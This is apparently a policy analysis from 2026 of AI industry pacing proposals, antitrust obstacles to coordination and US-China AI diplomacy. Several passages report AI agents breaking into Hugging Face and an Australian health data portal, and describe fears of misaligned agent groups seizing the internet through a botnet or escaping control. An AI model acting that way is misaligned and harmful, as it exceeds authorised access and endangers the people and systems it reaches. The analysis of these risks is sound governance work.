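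Amodei also came to see racing as more dangerous. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test, and that Amodei does not explain how he arrived at his forecast. A rival who doubts the forecast therefore cannot check his reasoning.

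### What the companies agreed on

Amodei's essay proposed three steps under the name "Pacing the Frontier", which is also the name of a public letter it links to. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for its rivals. Amodei considers the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

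Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI replied "Dario is right". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a version of the idea.

The companies agreed more on the danger than on the remedy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would do little about recursive self-improvement, because a company could still use its best unreleased model to build the next one.

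The exchange over evaluators came closest to a deal. One company promised to let evaluators in, and its main rival matched the promise within hours, without a treaty, a mediator or a payment. But the promise proved hard to carry out in full. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says they have not given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between access and secrecy in arms control. Better-designed inspections might reduce this conflict, so this part of the problem is at least partly a lack of analysis.

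### Delays without a promise from rivals

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. On 28 September, it also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

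On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; a delay of that length would halve a three-month lead.

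The delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the delay would cancel less than a quarter of that speed-up, and the year would still bring about 1.8 times as much improvement as a year at the old speed. In practice, research continues while pre-training is delayed.

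Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the dates because, as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the new training run begin. However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. False statements in such a filing carry legal penalties, so the filing is better evidence than an essay that the company delayed something and expected this to put it at a disadvantage.

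Anthropic's share price is less useful for judging whether investors expected the delay to hurt. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but a major share index added the company at the close of that day, and funds that track the index had to buy them.

These delays count against the strongest sceptical view, that racing is each company's best choice whatever its rivals do. If that were true, neither company would have slowed down without a promise from the others. OpenAI's pause also came soon after incidents that had changed the industry's view of the danger.

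But a company may also delay because it gains from the delay. Anthropic told investors that it wanted better protection against theft of its model weights, which is valuable even if no rival slows down. Limits on CFCs were similarly worthwhile for the United States before any other country accepted them. The delays therefore show that new information can change what a company does alone, but they are weaker evidence that it would sign a pact requiring much more.

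Anthropic was willing to give up some of its competitive advantage even before the July incidents, which Amodei says changed his mind about pacing. Tech Trenches reports that the company withheld its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei later estimated this had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

### Why both companies want common rules

Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They want shared standards so that a cautious company does not fall behind. Under their proposal, companies could pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model does. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the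 proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4. OpenAI decided to publish its own progress on this measure even though competitors could learn from it.

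According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal names no first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Researchers could solve some of these problems. If an independent laboratory ran a common test on every company's models, rivals would have a measure they could trust. But the companies would still have to decide where to set the limit and what should happen to a company that exceeded it.

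In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei relies more on law. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development. Public agencies or licensed testers could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities.

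The two proposals fit different games. Agreed standards and a trustworthy measure could be enough in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty. Amodei's September essay recommended regulation partly because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily. If he is right that some would refuse, OpenAI's standards would leave the companies that follow them exposed to those that don't.

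Amodei's figures give a rough idea of how much competition matters to Anthropic. The company will voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. He wants a law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long, before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. The two rules do not cover exactly the same models, and Anthropic describes the 14 days as an experiment, so competition may not explain the whole gap. Still, sceptics can reasonably infer that the company thinks a longer wait is right but will not adopt one unless its competitors do too.

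Amodei's position on a full pause is harder to classify. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely. A reliable agreement that included China would address the worry about authoritarian states but would not change how much he values the benefits, and only evidence about safety could change his belief that developers can manage the danger. The blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that bound everyone. Until he does, it is unclear whether distrust of China is the real obstacle or whether he would refuse even a perfectly enforced pause.

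Executives' public statements are an uncertain guide to what they believe. Altman may have given his warning out of fear, to prepare customers for delays or to discourage harsher regulation, and his words would look the same in each case. In the same months, AI progress also sped up, Anthropic sold shares for the first time, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, brought safety concerns to a wider public, as Alberto describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Nobody can separate the effect of better information on the companies' conduct from the effects of politics, publicity and money.

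The lack of a pact is also weak evidence so far, because Amodei published his two essays only eleven weeks apart. Companies that wanted an agreement might well need longer than that to write one, especially if their lawyers worried about signing it.

### How competition law treats a joint slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. According to an article in Lawfare, courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves and judge most others by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A joint pause by AI companies is a hard case. If two car makers told each other that a type of brake tends to fail, their customers would be safer. But if they also agreed to delay all new models for a year, their customers would lose a year of improvements, and the companies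 might save money that competition would have forced them to spend.

Cartel law is designed to keep rivals in a prisoner's dilemma. Two shops would both earn more if they agreed to keep prices high, but the law prevents them from making a dependable agreement, so their customers benefit. Amodei argues that when competition creates a danger, the same dilemma can hurt the public. He therefore asked for a narrow waiver, which Miller describes as permission for rival companies to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

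Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), Stan reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies on executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

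The suit makes the communication that an assurance game requires riskier. A company that says "we will slow down if you do" reassures its rivals, but it also gives a plaintiff evidence of an agreement. Executives who fear this may say less, and each company will then know less about what the others would do.

US officials have mostly resisted an antitrust waiver while leaving room for cooperation on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to a Mondaq legal analysis. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow companies to coordinate on safety and offered a meeting to any leading AI company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because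 the law does not forbid it.

Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies reassured companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. By analogy, AI companies could probably share reports of dangerous behaviour, flaws in their models and defensive techniques. The legal risk grows when they discuss release dates, investment in training or the speed of research. In a comment on an inquiry that the agencies opened in February 2026, the Mercatus Center argues that working with competitors can benefit consumers, but even it counts the suppression of innovation among the harms that regulators should look for.

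A company can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. A favourable letter reduces the risk of a lawsuit by the federal government. Consumers and state governments can still sue, although a court may find the department's view persuasive. Only Congress can create a new statutory exemption from antitrust law.

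### Whether the law is the real obstacle

Legal advice could change whether a company prefers joint pacing to racing. Suppose joint pacing is worth 6 to the company and mutual racing is worth 4. If the company lost an antitrust case, it would owe damages of 5, tripled to 15. If it puts the chance of losing at 20 per cent, the expected damages are 3. Pacing is then worth only 3, so the company prefers to race. If a business-review letter lowers its estimate to 5 per cent, the expected damages fall to 0.75 and pacing is worth 5.25. The company prefers pacing once its estimate falls below about 13 per cent.

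In this example, a lack of analysis is the obstacle if the company overestimates its legal risk or has not thought of a lawful version of the plan. A narrower agreement to share test results might achieve part of the aim at much lower risk. But if the company correctly estimates the chance of losing at 20 per cent, more legal analysis will only confirm that it should not sign. The obstacle is then the law, which Congress would have to change.

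Legislation would avoid the problem in another way. Companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with one another, so a law requiring them all to wait 90 days would need no waiver. Companies that sincerely want to slow down therefore have a good reason to ask for a law, and asking for one does not prove that they are unwilling to cooperate.

Antitrust law may well explain why no company has signed a pact on pace, though it allows each company to slow down by itself. It is a poor excuse for the lack of a common system for reporting incidents, since officials have indicated that sharing these reports can be legal. If companies still keep incidents secret, commercial embarrassment or reluctance to help competitors is a more likely reason than the Sherman Act.

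Lawyers had also identified the issue well before Amodei's essay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) considered forms of collaboration and the antitrust concerns they raise. The companies therefore had analysis, but not the official assurance they wanted. Requesting a business-review letter would be a useful test of their intentions, because they would have to describe a specific arrangement instead of supporting pacing in general.

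### The charge that regulation protects the leaders

Companies may also ask for regulation because it hurts their competitors. Il Foglio calls Amodei's plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, since Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators and then ask governments to impose them on everyone else. It borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists had moral reasons to support bans on alcohol sales, while bootleggers gained because the bans removed their legal competitors. Il Foglio argues Anthropic plays both roles.

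The charge predates the events of 2026. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear. But Anthropic had more to protect a year later. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the company winning it set the pace. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

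Regulation can favour large companies even when nobody intends it to. An audit programme that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but half the revenue of one with $100 million. The American Conservative expects such burdens to crush new companies. Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, although a successful start-up would still face the cost as its models approached that level.

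Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, but some of his proposals fit the accusation poorly. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause. A company seeking legal protection would probably ask for a single national rule and immunity. OpenAI says it wants an ecosystem in which many companies can succeed. The journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged Anthropic's leaders sincere, although sincere people can still favour rules that help their own company.

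A mandatory waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because followers could catch up while it waited, but it would also let that company earn money from its existing models for longer before a better one replaced them. Nobody can tell from the proposal alone which effect would be larger. It would depend on how far behind the followers were and how quickly customers change suppliers.

The charge is also a problem for sceptics, because if pacing would protect the leaders' profits, then the leaders have a selfish reason to agree on it, and their incentives cannot explain why they have no pact. This kind of self-interest explains the resistance from outside the group much better. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.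 Evidence that pacing was necessary would not be enough to reassure them, because they could accept the danger and still refuse to let Anthropic and OpenAI write the rules.

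## Washington and Beijing in 2026: domestic politics and limited deals

The last step in Amodei's September plan, coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, depends mainly on the United States and China. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but announced no limit on developing it.

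### The September agreement

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US and China had held no official talks on AI for two years. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds that gap remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, given how fast AI was advancing and how many incidents it had caused. At the last talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to try holding talks again.

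The first new session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That setting may make it easier to exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but trade negotiators rarely know how to evaluate an AI model.

Xi visited Washington later that month. The White House described the visit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports its main points on AI: the two countries would continue a dialogue on risks and benefits, meet again by November and set up a communication channel for incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* describes a similar account in an eight-point statement from China's foreign ministry. The governments also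 promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The two governments could not clearly agree even on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but Beijing said only that it respected the American wording.

Neither government explained which incidents would trigger a warning. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

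### The Shenzhen meeting

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side of the talks. In a speech on 10 November, he said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

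Several outside experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, expected less. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country saw the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, a US research organisation, expected no breakthrough but thought a modest agreement could support later ones.

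The leaders met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The account gives no date, staff or alert threshold for the channel, and no result from a November round of the dialogue. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation, but it describes no specific safety mechanism. If the November round took place, these accounts don't indicate that it settled what the September agreement had left open.

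The most specific result comes from a spoken remark by Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi's published remark about human control covers AI in general and does not mention the armed forces.

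Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, first as requiring humans to take part in any military decision that AI makes, and then as requiring that no major military operation begin without a human. A ship that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the second. Because there is no text to consult, each government can follow its own version, and neither can prove that the other has violated the understanding.

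### Global rules and chips

At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching. In September, he had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

China's stated position is almost the reverse. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson says that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed that the two countries discuss global rules and standards.

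Meanwhile, Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

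### Why the limited items passed

The table compares what the governments accepted with two things they did not. The entries are rough judgements.

| Item | Cost to each side | Checking needed | Effect on the race | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on risks | Officials' time | None | None directly | Agreed |
| Incident channel | Admitting some failures | Little | None directly | Agreed, without thresholds |
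| Human involvement in military decisions | Perhaps slower decisions | Extensive | Little | Reported, but not in writing |
| Freer sale of advanced chips | For the US, part of its lead | Little | Large | US tightened controls |
| Limits on development | The lead, or the chance to catch up | Extensive | Direct | None announced |

Every measure that passed required little sacrifice and did not affect the AI race. Most also needed little checking, so it is hard to know which feature mattered most, but two cases help to separate them. China could easily verify a promise to sell it chips, because the chips would either arrive or not, so poor verification cannot explain why Washington refused. Outsiders could hardly check who makes a decision inside a command centre, yet Bessent reports that both leaders accepted the military understanding. In 2026, the sacrifice required and the effect on the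 race seem to have mattered more than verification. Verification might still matter a great deal if the two governments negotiated a limit on development, because each would be tempted to cheat.

A comparison with nuclear weapons also favours the sceptics. The presidents met Vladimir Putin of Russia on the same day, and Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks. But according to EconoTimes, their declaration contained no new arms-control agreement. Governments have studied nuclear war for eighty years, so ignorance of the danger probably does not explain why the three stopped at dialogue. This is only weak evidence, because arms-control treaties take years to negotiate and a single meeting was unlikely to produce one.

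Analysts close to the talks attribute the result mainly to rivalry. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a former National Security Council official, said at a CFR panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has something to lose by stopping. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), an interviewee, Edelman, says the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Mutual interest is enough for a warning system, because a country benefits from hearing quickly about a runaway AI agent even if it distrusts the country reporting it.

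The obvious trade would be American chips for Chinese restraint, but China may no longer want the chips on offer. Bessent says that Nvidia's H200 remains the best chip China can buy under licence, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they build their own. He is not a neutral source, since weak Chinese demand makes American controls look less harmful to American companies. But if he is right, the H200 has little value as a concession. Newer chips would be worth more to China, but Washington most wants to keep those. Trump suggested that sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips might be possible in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, and by then China may want them less too. A better search for deals would run into the same problem unless it found something else to trade.

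### The work the incident channel still needs

The leaders have already agreed to the incident channel, but it still lacks a design, which is the reverse of what sceptics usually describe. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

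The experts VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Triolo would include an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and says any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Lowering the threshold would expose more of each country's failures to its rival, but with a high threshold the warning might come too late.

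Specialists could draft such rules without asking either president to give up an advantage. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders who endorse a dialogue without capable agencies create "a channel rather than a process". Those agencies must be able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step. If the channel starts to work once the agencies exist, the main obstacle was a lack of analysis. If the thresholds are ready and the governments still do not use the channel, they probably prefer to hide their accidents.

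In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen, a consultant who attended the summit's business meetings, argued for starting with easy subjects because early results can build trust. He was speaking of farm trade, which he contrasted with AI and chips. But an easy promise is weak evidence of how a government will behave when a promise is hard to keep. A state that plans to race can join a hotline as readily as one that would prefer to slow down. The first real alert would be better evidence, because a government that reports an accident at one of its own companies accepts embarrassment it could have avoided.

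### Politics in Washington

Trump could agree to a dialogue and a hotline without a vote in Congress, but a treaty would need the Senate's approval. These limited deals therefore avoid one of the domestic barriers in Putnam's two-level game.

Inside the administration, the visible dispute was over how fast to restrict chips. Bessent, the main American negotiator on AI safety, had complained of delays at Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, though he later played down their differences. He sees no contradiction between negotiating on safety and pressing for tighter controls on China, because he thinks American companies' lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use. On that view, a pause would be a security risk. Analysts could examine whether a lead protects against such attacks, but their findings would matter less to an official who also wants the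 lead for economic or military reasons.

Some members of Congress want much more than a hotline. In late November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, saying this could not wait until 2027. Her statement followed an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned against handing society over to AI. One legislator's demand doesn't mean that a majority agrees, but it does show that a warning from inside the industry can help politicians argue for a pause. The Republican Party lost ground in the November midterm elections, but voters had many other issues in mind, so the result doesn't show how much support a pause would have.

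Federal rules for AI companies also remain weak. The accord that Trump and leading technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary, so it gives Beijing little assurance about what those companies will do. California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents to state officials. Such laws could supply some of the domestic reporting that Triolo thinks a hotline needs, but states cannot negotiate with China, and Washington would still have to collect the reports and decide which to pass on.

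This weakness matters abroad because a government that leaves its companies largely to regulate themselves will find it harder to make promises on their behalf. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told ThePrint that Chinese officials had also expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models sufficiently. Domestic regulation would therefore help Washington negotiate a treaty, though sceptics usually cite the ability to regulate at home as a reason not to need one.

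### What is known about Beijing

In 2026, Xi, Wang and China's foreign ministry consistently called in public for cooperation, global rules or human control of AI. Xi also called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July.

It is unclear from these statements how much China would give up. A country that fears losing control of AI would want common rules, but so would one that is behind and hopes to slow the leader or influence the standards. Beijing also risks little by calling for a United Nations role while Washington rejects global regulation, because nobody will ask China to accept the result.

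According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the previous AI dialogue partly as a way to stabilise relations, much like past talks on climate, while Washington treated it as a matter of national security and risk management. If that is still true, Beijing benefits from regular meetings even when they produce no decisions.

When Xi hosted Trump in Shenzhen, chips may have been the more urgent concern. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thinks that China needed to stop a spiral of export controls and saw Trump as its best hope. Xi said that the two sides should keep unresolved disagreements from escalating. A government with these priorities would have good reason to welcome talks on AI safety and to keep them from becoming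 a new dispute.

China's military may have other priorities. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that it has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A firm rule on human involvement could slow those decisions, so the Shenzhen understanding might require Beijing to give up more than Xi's general language suggests. This could explain why the published Chinese account has no military clause, but so could a difference over what the presidents had agreed.

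This evidence is thin. Xinhua and Global Times are state media, and the scholars they quote seldom depart from official policy. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), for example, both experts quoted say better relations depend on American conduct. Foreign analysts have to infer Beijing's aims from speeches, delegation lists and gestures at airports. None of these sources shows what Xi's advisers tell him about the risks of AI, or whether his officials disagree about a pause. The payoff for mutual restraint that models in earlier sections assign to China is therefore a guess, even though it is their most important number.

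### The thesis that crises bring agreement

If incentives keep both governments to small steps, a disaster might change those incentives. Chatham House takes this view and calls such disasters "focusing events", meaning rare, visible shocks that concentrate harm and hold public attention. One of its examples is the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster, after which governments adopted binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. They managed this partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency gave them a place to negotiate.

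Chatham House examines three later crises in more detail.

| | Financial crash, 2007–08 | WannaCry, 2017 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffered | All major economies at once | Victims at random in 100 countries | Every country, amid mutual blame |
| Existing institutions | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | A new British cyber centre, no international body | A World Health Organization without enforcement powers |
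| Agreement on the cause | Clear | Fairly clear | Contested |
| International result | New bank rules and a stronger oversight board | Minimal | Little that lasted |

The financial crash wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to support the banks, then wrote tougher rules, including the Basel III requirements on how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries had little influence over those rules, although the crash and the response affected them too.

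WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it by buying an internet domain name. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but no international institution had the authority or the plans to do the same across borders.

COVID-19 was by far the deadliest of the three. Officials counted more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Yet governments competed for vaccines, argued about the origin of the virus and later adopted a Pandemic Agreement whose key commitments are missing or non-binding. The size of a disaster is therefore a poor predictor of whether governments will agree.

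Chatham House draws four conditions from these cases: the harm falls on all the major powers alike, capable institutions already exist, people agree on what happened, and somebody has the accepted authority to act quickly. The list is plausible, but three cases are too few to show which condition matters, especially since the financial crash met all four and COVID-19 met almost none. None of the cases involved two rivals each hoping to gain lasting power over the other, as an AI race might.

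The list also blurs the contrast between crisis and foresight. Shared harm changes incentives, but agreement on the cause depends on analysis, and officials have to build the institutions beforehand. Chatham House blames the failure over COVID-19 partly on an "epistemic collapse", in which politics discredited expertise and people no longer shared a view of the threat. Better evidence from sources that all sides trusted might have helped, though it would not have made vaccines less scarce.

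### What the incidents of 2026 moved

The AI incidents of 2026 are a small test. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (see the previous section). Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* describes how such incidents reached the agenda of the September summit.

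The July attack can't explain the decision to start a dialogue, because Trump and Xi had already agreed to one in May. The incident channel came after the attack, and its purpose closely matches the new danger. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent's possible topics included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The incidents probably gave the dialogue a more concrete subject and may have hastened the channel. But rivals often set up hotlines, and the two governments might have done so anyway.

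The incidents led to very little movement on limits. Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails in September and still opposed global regulation in November. Anyone applying Chatham House's conditions would have expected a modest response. The known harm was small and fell mainly outside China, so Beijing could treat it as an American failure. No international body had responsibility for AI accidents, and Trump, who had the authority to act quickly, did not want new rules. However, this prediction is easy to make in hindsight, and a sceptic could reach the same one by noting that the race was still attractive to both countries.

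Chatham House would not count the summer's events as the kind of disruption it has in mind, so they cannot refute its thesis. They are more useful for judging how a shock works, because they caused alarm but destroyed little, and no country lost a large part of its economy or army. The July attack had its effects mostly by changing what people believed and paid attention to. It changed Amodei's view of pacing and gave diplomats a topic, which is more than one would expect from information if the strong sceptical claim were right.

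An accident can persuade a government where a warning fails, because an accident is less likely than a warning if the danger is not real. Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance that AI agents are so hard to control that a serious escape happens in half of all years. Otherwise, it expects an escape in only 5 per cent of years. After a year with an escape, it should raise its estimate from 10 to about 53 per cent. Suppose instead that it receives an expert warning, and believes experts would issue one 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 40 per cent of the time if it were not. Its estimate should rise only to 14 per cent. If experts issued warnings only 6 per cent of the time when the danger was not real, a warning would raise the estimate as much as the escape does.

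A trusted forecast could therefore create some of the pressure for agreement that a crisis would, before anyone is hurt. More ordinary analysis is also missing. Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. He expects that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure will rely on the machine's advice, and deadly mistakes will recur until a catastrophe forces governments to reconsider. He told VOA that this work should be done before such a catastrophe.
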